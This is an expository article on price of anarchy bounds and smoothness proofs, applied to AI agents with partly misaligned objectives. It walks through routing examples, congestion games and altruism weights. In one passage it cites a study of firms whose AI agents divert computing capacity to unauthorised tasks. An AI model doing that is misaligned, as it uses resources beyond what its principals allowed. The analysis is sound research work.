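# Bounding the welfare cost of partially misaligned AI agents with price of anarchy results

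## What the price of anarchy measures

The price of anarchy is a ratio from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. It divides the total cost of the worst outcome that self-interested participants can settle into by the lowest total cost they could achieve together. A ratio of 1 means that self-interest does no harm, and a ratio of 2 means that it can at most double the total cost. Computer scientists proposed the ratio in 1999 to study internet traffic and have since proved bounds on it for road networks, auctions and the placement of facilities.

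The ratio is relevant to AI because people and firms now delegate tasks to AI agents, programs that act on their behalf, and these agents interact in markets and on shared networks. An agent's objective may conflict with those of other agents. It may also differ from the goals of the agent's principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. A bound on the price of anarchy holds for every equilibrium, so nobody needs to predict which one the agents will reach. This guarantee would be useful if the existing bounds cover such agents.

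### Games and equilibria

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a cost for each player that depends on everyone's actions. An outcome s consists of one action per player, and Cᵢ(s) is player i's cost in that outcome. The social cost C(s) is the single number used to judge an outcome, usually the sum of the players' costs. Some games use benefits instead of costs, and the corresponding sum is called the social welfare.

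A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own action. Formally, an outcome s is an equilibrium if Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative action s′ᵢ, where Cᵢ is player i's cost and s₋ᵢ is the other players' actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each has a cost of 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector has a cost of 0 and the other player has a cost of 7. Defecting lowers a player's cost whatever the other does (from 1 to 0, or from 7 to 5), so the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Its social cost is 10 and the lowest possible is 2, so the price of anarchy is 10/2 = 5.

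Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium in definite actions because some player always wants to switch. Every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise independently of one another. A coarse correlated equilibrium also allows the players' actions to be correlated. It is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no player would gain on average by switching to one fixed action: E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i and action s′ᵢ, where E denotes the average over the distribution.

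Two drivers each choose one of two lanes. A driver's cost is 1 when alone in a lane and 2 when they share. A signal sends one driver left and the other right at random, so each driver's cost is always 1. A driver who ignored the signal and always went left would meet the other half the time, for an average cost of 1.5, so neither has a reason to ignore it. Without the signal, the drivers would also be in equilibrium if each tossed their own coin to choose a lane, but each would have an average cost of 1.5.

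Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so a bound that holds for all coarse correlated equilibria is stronger than one that holds only for Nash equilibria. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) explains that the stronger bound is useful in practice because finding a Nash equilibrium can be computationally intractable, whereas simple learning procedures bring the long-run record of play close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Software agents that adjust by trial and error may well never reach a Nash equilibrium.

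### Pigou's two roads

The standard example of a price of anarchy goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou. In 1920 he described, without using numbers, two roads between the same two places. Drivers left to themselves would spread out until both roads were equally troublesome. Moving a few carts off the busier road might then help its remaining drivers a great deal and barely slow the other road, so a well-chosen tax on the busier road could improve matters. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, recounts that Pigou meant the example to support a different claim, about industries with diminishing returns, and dropped it from later editions after the economist Frank Knight showed that it did not support that claim. Transport economists revived the example in the 1950s.

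In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) use a numerical version of this example. One unit of traffic has to cross. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it.

At equilibrium everyone takes the short road, because if anyone were on the long road, the short one would take less than an hour and that driver would switch. The average journey therefore lasts one hour. If a planner sent a share x of drivers down the short road, the average would be x·x + (1 − x)·1 hours. This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

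No driver is worse off under the planner's split, since half still take an hour and the other half take thirty minutes. The split is unstable, though, because each driver on the long road could save almost half an hour by switching. A driver on the short road considers only their own delay of x and ignores the delay they add for the other drivers there, which also totals x. An extra driver on the short road therefore adds 2x to total travel time, while one on the long road adds an hour. These are equal at x = 1/2, which is why the optimum lies there.

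Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no network has a price of anarchy above 4/3, the value in the two-road example, if the delay on each link has the form ax + b, with a and b nonnegative. The bound holds for networks of any shape, with any number of origins and destinations. They assume nonatomic players, a continuum of drivers who each have a negligible effect on traffic, as opposed to atomic players, who are finite in number and each have a noticeable effect.

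The proof starts by halving the equilibrium traffic on every link. With delays of this form, adding a driver to any route then increases total travel time by the travel time on that route at equilibrium. Those times are equal on all the routes in use between the same two places, and no unused route is faster, so the halved pattern minimizes total travel time for half the drivers. Its total is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. Bringing back the other drivers adds at least half of the equilibrium total, since each adds at least an equilibrium travel time. Any way of carrying all the traffic therefore takes at least three quarters of the equilibrium total. Both bounds, 1/4 and 1/2, are exact on Pigou's roads.

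The guarantee depends heavily on the shape of the delays. If the short road takes x^p hours instead of x, everyone still uses it at equilibrium and the average is still one hour. But a planner can now divert a small share of drivers and make the short road very fast for the rest, so the best average falls towards zero as p grows. The ratio is about 3.5 at p = 10, and it has no upper limit. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved a weaker result that holds for arbitrary delays: the total travel time of selfish drivers is never more than that of twice as many drivers routed optimally. A price of anarchy bound applies to a class of games, so using one requires knowing something about the cost functions of the particular game.

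### The worst equilibrium and the best

The ratio is slightly older than the routing theorem. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed it in *Worst-case equilibria* for agents who send traffic over a few parallel links. They defined social cost as the expected load on the busiest link, rather than the sum of the players' costs. Suppose two agents with one unit of traffic each choose between two identical links by tossing coins. Half the time they choose the same link, which then carries 2; otherwise the busiest link carries 1. The expected maximum is 1.5, while a coordinator would achieve 1. *Worst-case equilibria* proves that 3/2 is the worst possible ratio for two identical links, however many agents share them. With m links the worst ratio grows without limit, though very slowly, roughly as log m / log log m.

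Earlier work had mostly compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. In the journal version of their paper, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) explain that they chose the worst equilibrium because they wanted to measure what a system loses when nobody coordinates it. They first called the measure the "coordination ratio". Papadimitriou introduced the current name, "price of anarchy", in 2001.

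The older comparison, the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, is called the price of stability. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues studied it in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, first presented in 2004, for players who build a network together and split the cost of each link equally among its users. In a related paper on network design, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues credit Schulz and Stier with an earlier study of the same ratio in routing with limited capacity.

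A small game shows how far apart the two ratios can be. In it, k players all need to connect the same two points, and each can choose between two links, one costing 1 in total and the other costing k in total.

- If everyone uses the cheap link, each pays 1/k. Nobody wants to leave, and the total is 1, which is optimal.
- If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays k/k = 1. A player who moved alone to the cheap link would bear its whole cost, which is also 1, and so gains nothing by moving. This too is an equilibrium, with a total of k.

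The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is k, the number of players. With a hundred players, the same game can end in an equilibrium with the optimal total cost or one with a hundred times that cost, depending on where the players start.

The best equilibrium is not always optimal. Suppose that k players can share one link costing slightly more than 1, while player i also has a private link costing 1/i. Sharing is cheapest overall, but player k's share of the common link is slightly more than 1/k, so that player switches to its private link. This raises the remaining players' shares, so player k − 1 switches for the same reason, and so on until everyone uses a private link. The total cost is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, or about 5.2 for a hundred players. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the price of stability in these cost-sharing games is never higher than this sum. In their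 proof, players start from the optimum and improve their own positions one at a time. Each move lowers a quantity called the potential, which is always at least the true cost and at most that cost multiplied by the sum. The players must therefore stop at an equilibrium whose cost is at most the optimal cost multiplied by the sum.

Which ratio matters depends on whether anyone can choose the starting point. A platform that proposes a plan to all the agents using it can aim for the best equilibrium, though Anshelevich and colleagues also showed that finding a low-cost equilibrium is computationally hard in general. When different firms deploy agents with no common protocol, no one can choose the starting point, so the worst-case ratio is the safer figure. The two ratios are equal in Pigou's example because every equilibrium of nonatomic routing has the same total cost.

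For costs, both ratios are at least 1, and larger values are worse. The corresponding figure for welfare is the share of the maximum achieved at an equilibrium, so a guarantee of 1/2 means that at least half of the maximum welfare is achieved.

### Two gaps

In Pigou's example, the people who choose the routes also sit in the traffic. Most classical results likewise define the social cost as the sum of the players' own costs. They measure the loss that arises when players' objectives differ, or when players with compatible objectives fail to coordinate. The second kind of loss can occur even if the k players above care only about the total cost. They can still be stuck on the expensive link, because one player moving alone would leave that link in use and raise the total from k to k + 1.

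AI agents introduce another gap, between the agents' objectives and the human welfare used to judge the outcome. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes problems of cooperation between agents from problems of control between an agent and its principal. It also extends price of anarchy ideas to games that are only a proxy for the game that matters.

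A change to Pigou's roads illustrates the difference. Suppose that navigation agents choose every driver's route by travel time alone, and that the short road also costs each user fuel and wear worth half an hour. The agents ignore this extra cost, so they still send everyone down the short road. The price of anarchy in travel time is still 4/3, but each driver now bears a true cost of 1.5 hours. The best arrangement sends a quarter of the drivers down the short road, for an average cost of 15/16 of an hour, so the true ratio is 1.6. If the drivers chose for themselves and counted the full cost, they would split evenly between the roads at an average cost of 1 hour, about 7 per cent above the best. Most of the loss therefore comes from the agents' incomplete objective rather than from conflict among the drivers.

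The loss grows with the omitted cost. If fuel and wear are worth c hours, with c at least 1, everyone should take the long road at a cost of 1. The agents still choose the short one, at a true cost of 1 + c. The ratio of their true cost to the optimum is therefore 1 + c, which has no upper bound, while the ratio that the classical theorem bounds stays at 4/3. Cooperation would not eliminate the loss. Agents that jointly minimised total travel time would still send half the traffic down the short road, and the average true cost would be 3/4 + c/2.

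The failure can be traced to an assumption in the smoothness argument, the standard method of proof, which normally takes the social cost to be the sum of the players' costs. Roughgarden notes that the method still works if the social cost is lower than that sum. In the example with half an hour of fuel and wear, the social cost is higher, since the drivers' costs total 1.5 and the agents' costs total 1. A theorem about the drivers' costs therefore needs a further assumption that limits how far the agents' costs can differ from them.

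Economists have begun to model this mismatch directly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) treats an AI shopper with imperfectly specified preferences as if its human principal were making mistakes. The resulting distortions disappear if each consumer is too small to move prices and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Independence looks doubtful when many shoppers run on the same underlying model. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) studies firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity to an unauthorised task, and finds that an economy may have one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers imply a single equilibrium with relatively low diversion. These answers are thin evidence against the worse, high-diversion equilibrium, which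 a price of anarchy bound would have to cover.

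## How a smoothness argument proves a bound

Roughgarden showed that many seemingly unrelated proofs of price of anarchy bounds, for traffic, auctions and facility placement, follow one pattern, which he called a smoothness argument. The argument considers what happens when each player switches to its part of the optimum while the others keep their strategies. Bounding the players' costs after these switches also bounds the price of anarchy.

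### The condition and the proof

Let s be any outcome, let o be an outcome with the lowest social cost, and let oᵢ be player i's action in o. Suppose that player 1 switches from its action in s to o₁ while everyone else stays put. Player 1 then switches back, player 2 takes its turn, and so on. Add up what each player pays at the moment of its own switch. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every outcome s,

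Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s),

where λ is positive and μ is less than 1. Small values of λ and μ mean that the other players cannot do much harm to a player who takes up its part of the optimum alone.

Now let s be a Nash equilibrium. The proof has three lines:

1. C(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(s), because the social cost is no more than the sum of the players' costs.
2. Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ), because no player gains by switching alone, and in particular none gains by switching to oᵢ.
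3. Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s), by smoothness.

Together they give C(s) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s). Subtracting μ·C(s) from both sides and dividing by (1 − μ)·C(o) gives C(s)/C(o) ≤ λ/(1 − μ). A game may be smooth for many pairs (λ, μ). The robust price of anarchy is the lowest bound given by any of these pairs.

A gap between agents' objectives and human welfare can make the first line of the proof false. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, call a social cost "sum-bounded" if it satisfies this line. The navigation agents that ignored fuel and wear violate that condition.

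Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, studied what happens when the two sums differ. If the players' costs add up to less than the social cost, as they can when an operator pays rebates to road users, the argument does not apply. If they always add up to more, as they do when the operator charges tolls that do not count as a social cost, the argument is valid but its bound is higher than necessary. Their remedy is a different condition:

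Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) + C(s) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s).

At an equilibrium, the first sum is at least as large as the second, so the left side is at least C(s). This gives the bound λ/(1 − μ) without using the first line of the old proof.

For the navigation agents, with an omitted cost of c hours (c at least 1), the new condition holds with λ = 1 + c and μ = 0. The bound is then 1 + c, which equals the loss calculated earlier. Smoothness arguments can therefore apply to agents with the wrong objective, but only if λ and μ are calculated from both the agents' costs and the true costs.

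### Congestion games

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as roads or servers, and the cost of using a resource depends on how many players use it. Suppose the players are atomic and a resource with x users costs each of them ax + b, with a and b nonnegative.

Take one resource, with x users in the outcome s and y users in the optimum o. A player who switches alone to its part of the optimum finds at most x + 1 users there, including itself. The resource is in the optimal set of y players, so it adds at most (a(x + 1) + b)·y to the total cost of the switches. Its contribution to C(o) is (ay + b)·y, and its contribution to C(s) is (ax + b)·x. The terms in b cause no difficulty if λ is at least 1 and μ is nonnegative. The game is therefore smooth if

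y(x + 1) ≤ λy² + μx²

for all whole numbers x and y.

Two cases determine the best constants. With x = 1 and y = 1, the inequality requires λ + μ ≥ 2. With x = 2 and y = 1, it requires λ + 4μ ≥ 3. Among the pairs that satisfy both conditions, λ/(1 − μ) is smallest at λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, where both hold with equality. These constants also satisfy the inequality in every other case. For y = 1 it reduces to (x − 1)(x − 2) ≥ 0, which holds for every whole number, though not for 1.5. It holds trivially for y = 0 and strictly for y ≥ 2. The price of anarchy is therefore at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2, a bound that two groups of researchers proved independently in 2005.

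A game with three players and six resources reaches this bound. Each resource costs every user an amount equal to its number of users, and each player has two options:

| Player | Short option | Long option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | u₀, v₀ | u₁, v₁, v₂ |
| 1 | u₁, v₁ | u₂, v₂, v₀ |
| 2 | u₂, v₂ | u₀, v₀, v₁ |

If everyone takes the short option, nobody shares a resource, so each player has a cost of 2 and the total is 6. If everyone takes the long option, each player has one resource to itself and shares each of two others with one other player, so its cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the total is 15. If one player switched back to its short option, it would join one other user on the first resource and two on the second, for a cost of 2 + 3 = 5. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and its total cost is 15/6 = 5/2 times the optimum. Every resource has one user in the optimum and one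 or two in the equilibrium, which are the two cases that determined λ and μ.

With nonatomic players the "+1" disappears, because a single driver has no noticeable effect on a road. The condition becomes xy ≤ λy² + μx², where x and y can now be any nonnegative amounts of traffic. It holds with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, since y² + x²/4 − xy = (y − x/2)², which is never negative. The bound is therefore 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3, which Roughgarden and Tardos had reached by halving the equilibrium traffic. The two sides of the condition are equal only when y = x/2, as on Pigou's short road.

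Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses gave a geometric proof of the nonatomic bounds. For a delay of the form ax + b, they bound the area of a rectangle inside the triangle between the delay line and its height at the equilibrium traffic. The rectangle covers at most half of the triangle, and the triangle's area is at most half of the equilibrium cost, so the rectangle's area is at most a quarter of that cost.

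The difference between 4/3 and 5/2 comes entirely from the "+1". In the three-player game, players avoid the short options because switching to one would add to its congestion. A few agents that each place a noticeable load on shared servers can therefore get stuck in worse arrangements than many small agents would. Steeper costs also weaken the guarantee. For polynomial costs of degree d, the worst-case ratio for atomic players grows exponentially with d, but does not depend on the number of players or the size of the network.

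The same constants give a version of Roughgarden and Tardos's comparison with twice as many drivers, for atomic players with affine costs. Suppose the optimum has to serve two copies of every player. Each copy gives its own equilibrium inequality, so the proof starts from 2·C(s) instead of C(s), and the equilibrium costs at most λ/(2 − μ) = (5/3)/(5/3) = 1 times as much as that optimum.

### Half of the best welfare

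When players seek payoffs instead of avoiding costs, the inequalities turn round. Write Πᵢ for player i's payoff and W for social welfare, and let o be an outcome with the highest welfare. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if

Σᵢ Πᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·W(o) − μ·W(s)

for every outcome s. If the payoffs never add up to more than the welfare, the same three steps show that every equilibrium achieves at least a share λ/(1 + μ) of the maximum. As *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) notes, computer scientists usually report the reciprocal, so their price of anarchy of 2 is a guaranteed share of 1/2.

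Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, introduced the best-known class of such games, the valid utility games. Each player chooses some items from a common set, such as sites for shops, and welfare depends only on which items at least one player has chosen. Choosing more items never lowers welfare, but returns diminish, meaning that an item adds at least as much to a small collection as to a larger one that contains it. For instance, a town's first pharmacy is worth more to its residents than its tenth. Each player must also earn at least what its choices add to welfare, and the payoffs together must not exceed the welfare.

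The proof of smoothness starts with all the items that the players choose in s, then adds the first player's optimal items, the second player's, and so on. The final collection contains everything in o, so its value is at least W(o), and the additions together raised the value by at least W(o) − W(s).

Now suppose instead that player i alone switches to oᵢ. It earns at least what its optimal items add to the other players' choices in s. Those choices form a smaller collection than the one to which the same items were an addition in the sequence, so by diminishing returns they add at least as much here. Summing over the players gives

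Σᵢ Πᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ W(o) − W(s).

This is smoothness with λ = μ = 1, and every equilibrium therefore achieves at least half of the maximum welfare.

The bound cannot be improved for the class as a whole. Suppose k firms can serve a city worth k in total, split equally among those that serve it. Every firm but the first could instead serve a town of its own worth 1. At the optimum, the first firm serves the city and the others serve their towns, for a total welfare of 2k − 1. If all of them serve the city, each earns 1. Moving to a town would also earn 1, so this is an equilibrium, with a welfare of k. With a hundred firms, equilibrium welfare is 100/199 of the optimum, or just over half. The other firms in the city add nothing to welfare but still receive a share of what the first firm could have provided alone.

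The condition that each player's payoff is at least what they add to welfare links private objectives to welfare in these games. Without it, an agent might have no reason to take an action that is valuable to everyone else, and the guarantee of half the optimal welfare would no longer hold. Payoffs larger than a player's contribution do less damage, because the second condition limits them.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a game in which decision-makers choose ranking technologies, such as AI tools, and may all adopt the same one. This game is also (1, 1)-smooth under stochastic consistency, an assumption that several standard models of noisy rankings satisfy. Excessive uniformity therefore loses at most half of the achievable welfare, as long as the payoffs in the model reflect the welfare that matters.

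### Agents that randomise or follow signals

Only the second line of the proof uses the equilibrium assumption, and it involves just one alternative for each player, a fixed action oᵢ that does not depend on what the others do. The third line holds at every outcome, equilibrium or not.

These two facts extend the bound to coarse correlated equilibria. We average each line of the proof over the distribution of outcomes. The first and third lines still hold because they hold at each outcome. The second still holds because, in a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains on average by switching to one fixed action, such as oᵢ. The expected social cost is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum.

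The bound also covers two narrower notions: mixed Nash equilibria, in which the players randomise independently, and correlated equilibria, in which each player receives a private recommendation and has no reason to deviate after seeing it. Some valid utility games have no equilibrium in which every player picks a definite action, but they still have a mixed one, so there is always an equilibrium to which the guarantee of one half applies. The guarantee also applies to the average outcome of learning agents with vanishing regret.

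Roughgarden illustrates the differences with four players who each choose one of six resources. A player's cost is the number of players using its resource.

- If all four choose different resources, each pays 1. This is both an equilibrium and the optimum.
- If each player picks a resource at random, it meets half a player on average and pays 1.5. This is a mixed equilibrium.
- Suppose that a signal picks either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered resources and spreads the four players over those three, so that two of them share. The average cost is again 1.5. A player who committed beforehand to one resource would also pay 1.5 on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who has seen its recommendation knows which three resources are empty and could move to one of them and pay 1.

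All of these costs are well within the bound of 5/2. When every player chooses one link from the same set of parallel links with affine costs, the worst equilibrium in definite actions costs exactly 4/3 times the optimum. The mixed equilibrium above costs 3/2 times the optimum, so no smoothness argument could prove the 4/3 bound. The known proofs of that bound rely on special properties of equilibria in definite actions, and the bound fails for agents that randomise.

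Some games are not smooth. In certain models of network formation, players pay for links and incur an infinite cost if the network is disconnected. Even when s and o are both connected, one player's switch from its action in s to its action in o can disconnect the network, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness inequality. Researchers have still found useful bounds for the Nash equilibria of such games by choosing each player's alternative action based on the other players' actions.

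### When the bound is exact

Roughgarden calls a class of games tight if the best smoothness bound for the class equals the worst ratio among its Nash equilibria in which no agent randomizes. He proved that congestion games are tight for any set of permitted cost functions that are nonnegative and never fall as users are added. Valid utility games are tight too. In a tight class, the worst-case guarantee is the same whether agents settle into a Nash equilibrium or only a coarse correlated one.

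The games that reach these bounds are unusual. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that whenever a congestion game attains the worst ratio for its class, every player is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the social optimum. The three-player game has this property, since both options cost 5.

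If players strictly prefer their equilibrium actions, the bound improves. Suppose the one-at-a-time switches would raise the players' combined cost by a share S of the equilibrium cost. The second line of the proof then starts from (1 + S)·C(s), and the bound falls to λ/(1 − μ + S), or to 1 if that is larger. With affine costs and S = 1/2, the bound is 10/7, or about 1.43, instead of 2.5. Hill and colleagues found even lower bounds for some values of S by computer, and conclude that worst-case equilibria are probably rare.

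*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about learning. It shows that the worst-case equilibria in congestion games are unstable, so almost no starting point leads to them under natural learning dynamics.

Both results concern the exact worst case, and equilibria nearly as bad can be stable. If the cost of the v resources in the three-player game is lowered to 0.9 per user, each player's cost is 4.6 at the bad equilibrium and would be 4.7 after switching, so all of them strictly prefer to stay. Each player's cost at the optimum is 1.9, so the ratio is still 2.42. Strict equilibria like this one attract learning agents that start close enough. The results are a reason to expect a ratio below 5/2 in a typical game, but they do not justify a much lower guarantee for the whole class.

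Piliouras and colleagues also show that the ratio can far exceed 5/2 if a and b are not required to be nonnegative. Suppose each resource in the original three-player game costs x − 0.99 instead of x. The cost is still positive and rising for any whole number of users. At the optimum, a player's short option costs 0.02. At the bad equilibrium, the long option costs 2.03, and players don't switch back because the short option would cost them 3.02. The ratio is about 100, and it grows without limit as the cost of using a resource alone approaches zero. A cost function fitted to data could easily have a negative b, and the 5/2 guarantee would then not apply.

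The choice of zero also matters when the costs or benefits measure how well off people are. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) point out that the standard theory of choice under risk leaves the zero and the unit of each person's utility arbitrary. Changing them for one person changes the sum of utilities, and therefore the price of anarchy and the smoothness constants. They develop a version of smoothness for a welfare measure that multiplies utilities instead of adding them, and the resulting bounds do not depend on the choice of zero or unit. The usual bounds on total welfare require a common scale on which one person's gains can offset another's losses.

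## How the bound changes as agents give more weight to total welfare

A partly aligned agent gives some weight to the total cost and the rest to its own. As the weight on the total cost grows, the price of anarchy falls towards 1 in some games, but in others the guarantee stays the same or gets worse. In cost-sharing games, the price of anarchy is unbounded when agents care only about the total cost.

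### The altruism weight

Chen and colleagues describe such agents with an altruism weight α between 0 and 1. Agent i chooses its action to minimise a perceived cost

Pᵢ(s) = (1 − α)·Cᵢ(s) + α·C(s).

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 1 minimises the total. If the social cost is the sum of the agents' costs, agent i's perceived cost Pᵢ is its own cost plus α times everyone else's. The agent will accept an extra cost of 1 if this saves the others more than 1/α in total. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues point out in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (2014) that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, where genetic relatedness takes the place of α. The price of anarchy still compares true social costs, not perceived ones. All agents here have the same α, and populations with unequal weights can behave quite differently.

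In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player has a cost of 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector has a cost of 0 and the other player has a cost of 7. When both cooperate, each perceives a cost of 1 + α, and defecting would change this to 7α, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once α reaches 1/6. When both defect, each perceives a cost of 5 + 5α, and cooperating alone would change this to 7, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium until α exceeds 2/5. Between those two values, both outcomes are equilibria, so the price of stability has dropped from 5 to 1 but the price of anarchy is still 5.

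*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) derives similar thresholds for agents that maximise the logarithm of their own payoff plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, an α of at most 1 can make cooperation stable only if the product of the two players' payoffs is no higher when only one player defects than when both cooperate.

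### A smoothness condition for altruists

Roughgarden's inequality fails if perceived costs simply replace the agents' own costs on its left side. Each perceived cost includes α times the total cost, so with n agents the left side includes αn times the total, which is five times the total for ten agents with α = 1/2. If an outcome costs far more than the optimum and no single switch changes the total much, μ would have to be about 5 in this example for the inequality to hold, but the proof needs μ below 1.

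Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting only the part of the total that an agent's switch changes. Write C₋ᵢ(s) for C(s) − Cᵢ(s), the cost to everyone but agent i. Their condition is that, for every outcome s,

Σᵢ [Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + α·(C₋ᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − C₋ᵢ(s))] ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s).

The bracket holds agent i's own cost after it switches to its part of the optimum, plus α times the resulting increase in the others' cost. At an equilibrium no switch lowers an agent's perceived cost, so

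Cᵢ(s) + α·C₋ᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + α·C₋ᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Moving α·C₋ᵢ(s) to the right side shows that Cᵢ(s) is at most the bracket. Summing over all agents gives C(s) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s), which yields the usual bound λ/(1 − μ). The bound extends to coarse correlated equilibria for the same reason as before. When the social cost is the sum of the agents' costs, the condition is the one Chandan and colleagues proposed, applied to perceived costs.

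For congestion games with costs of the form ax + b, it is enough to study resources that cost each of their x users exactly x. An agent that joins such a resource pays x + 1 and adds 1 to the cost of each of the x users already there. An agent that leaves it saves 1 for each of the x − 1 users who remain. With x users in s and y in the optimum, the resource adds at most

y(x + 1 + αx) − αx(x − 1)

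to the left side, and this must not exceed λy² + μx². The two cases that fixed the constants for selfish agents fix them again. With x = y = 1 the condition requires λ + μ ≥ 2 + α, and with x = 2 and y = 1 it requires λ + 4μ ≥ 3. Both hold with equality at λ = (5 + 4α)/3 and μ = (1 − α)/3, which gives a bound of (5 + 4α)/(2 + α). As α goes from 0 to 1, μ falls from 1/3 to 0, but λ rises from 5/3 to 3, and the bound goes up from 2.5 to 3. Caragiannis and colleagues had proved this bound in 2010 for equilibria in definite actions.

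### The bounds at three levels of altruism

The table gives the results for selfish agents, agents that weigh their own cost and the total equally, and agents that care only about the total. The cost-sharing figures are for ten agents, and Hₙ stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. In a symmetric single-resource game, every agent picks one resource from the same list.

| Game | Measure | Formula | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
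|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, costs ax + b | Price of anarchy | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, n = 10 | Price of anarchy | n/(1 − α) | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Symmetric single-resource, costs ax + b | Price of anarchy, definite actions only | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Valid utility | Guaranteed share of the best welfare | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Congestion, costs ax + b | Upper bound on the price of stability | 2/(1 + α) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
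| Cost sharing, n = 10 | Upper bound on the price of stability | (1 − α)Hₙ + α | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues state the result for valid utility games as a price of anarchy of 2, the reciprocal of the share shown here.

The bounds on the best equilibrium all improve with α. Their proofs use the same potential argument as for selfish players, but for altruists the potential is (1 − α) times that of the selfish game plus α times the social cost. In a cost-sharing game, this potential is between 1 and [(1 − α)Hₙ + α] times the social cost, which gives the bound in the table. At α = 1 the potential equals the social cost, so the optimum is an equilibrium.

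The figure for congestion games can be improved. Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, proved an exact price of stability of (√3 + 1)/(√3 + α), which is 1.58 for selfish agents, 1.22 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1. In their model, an agent that shares a resource with x − 1 others perceives a load of 1 + ρ(x − 1). This is equivalent to the model with weight α when ρ = 1 + α, because each other user delays the agent by 1, and the agent delays that user by 1, which counts at weight α.

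### How altruists get stuck

Ten agents with α = 1/2 each need one of two facilities. Facility A costs 1 in total and facility B costs 20. If all ten use B, each pays 2. An agent that moved alone to A would pay 1 and save 1, but the other nine would have to cover the whole cost of B, so their combined bill would rise from 18 to 20. The agent gives that increase of 2 half weight, which exactly cancels its own saving, so it has no reason to move. The outcome is an equilibrium with 20 times the optimal cost.

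If the ten agents are selfish, they all choose A, because A always costs an agent at most 1 and B always costs at least 2. The price of anarchy of this game is 1 for selfish agents and 20 for agents that give half of their weight to total welfare.

In the general version, B costs n/(1 − α), which is 100 for ten agents with α = 0.9. If α = 1, B can cost any amount, because one agent leaving always adds 1 to the total.

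An altruist makes some moves that a selfish agent would refuse, because they hurt the agent and help others by more. This removes the bad equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. An altruist also refuses some moves that a selfish agent would make, because they help the agent and hurt others. This creates a bad equilibrium in the cost-sharing game, because the refused move would have set off a chain of improvements. Once one agent has left B, every other agent with α below 1 wants to follow, and the last to leave saves the group 20.

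The same thing happens with congestion. The three-player game from the previous section reaches the bound for altruists if each v resource costs 1 + α per user instead of 1. With α = 1, each player's cost is 3 if all take the short option and 9 if all take the long one. If one player switches from the long option to the short one, its own cost falls from 9 to 8 and the others' costs rise by 1 in total. A fully altruistic player is indifferent to this switch, so the group may remain at three times the optimal cost. A selfish player would switch, the other two would then gain by switching too, and all three would reach the optimum.

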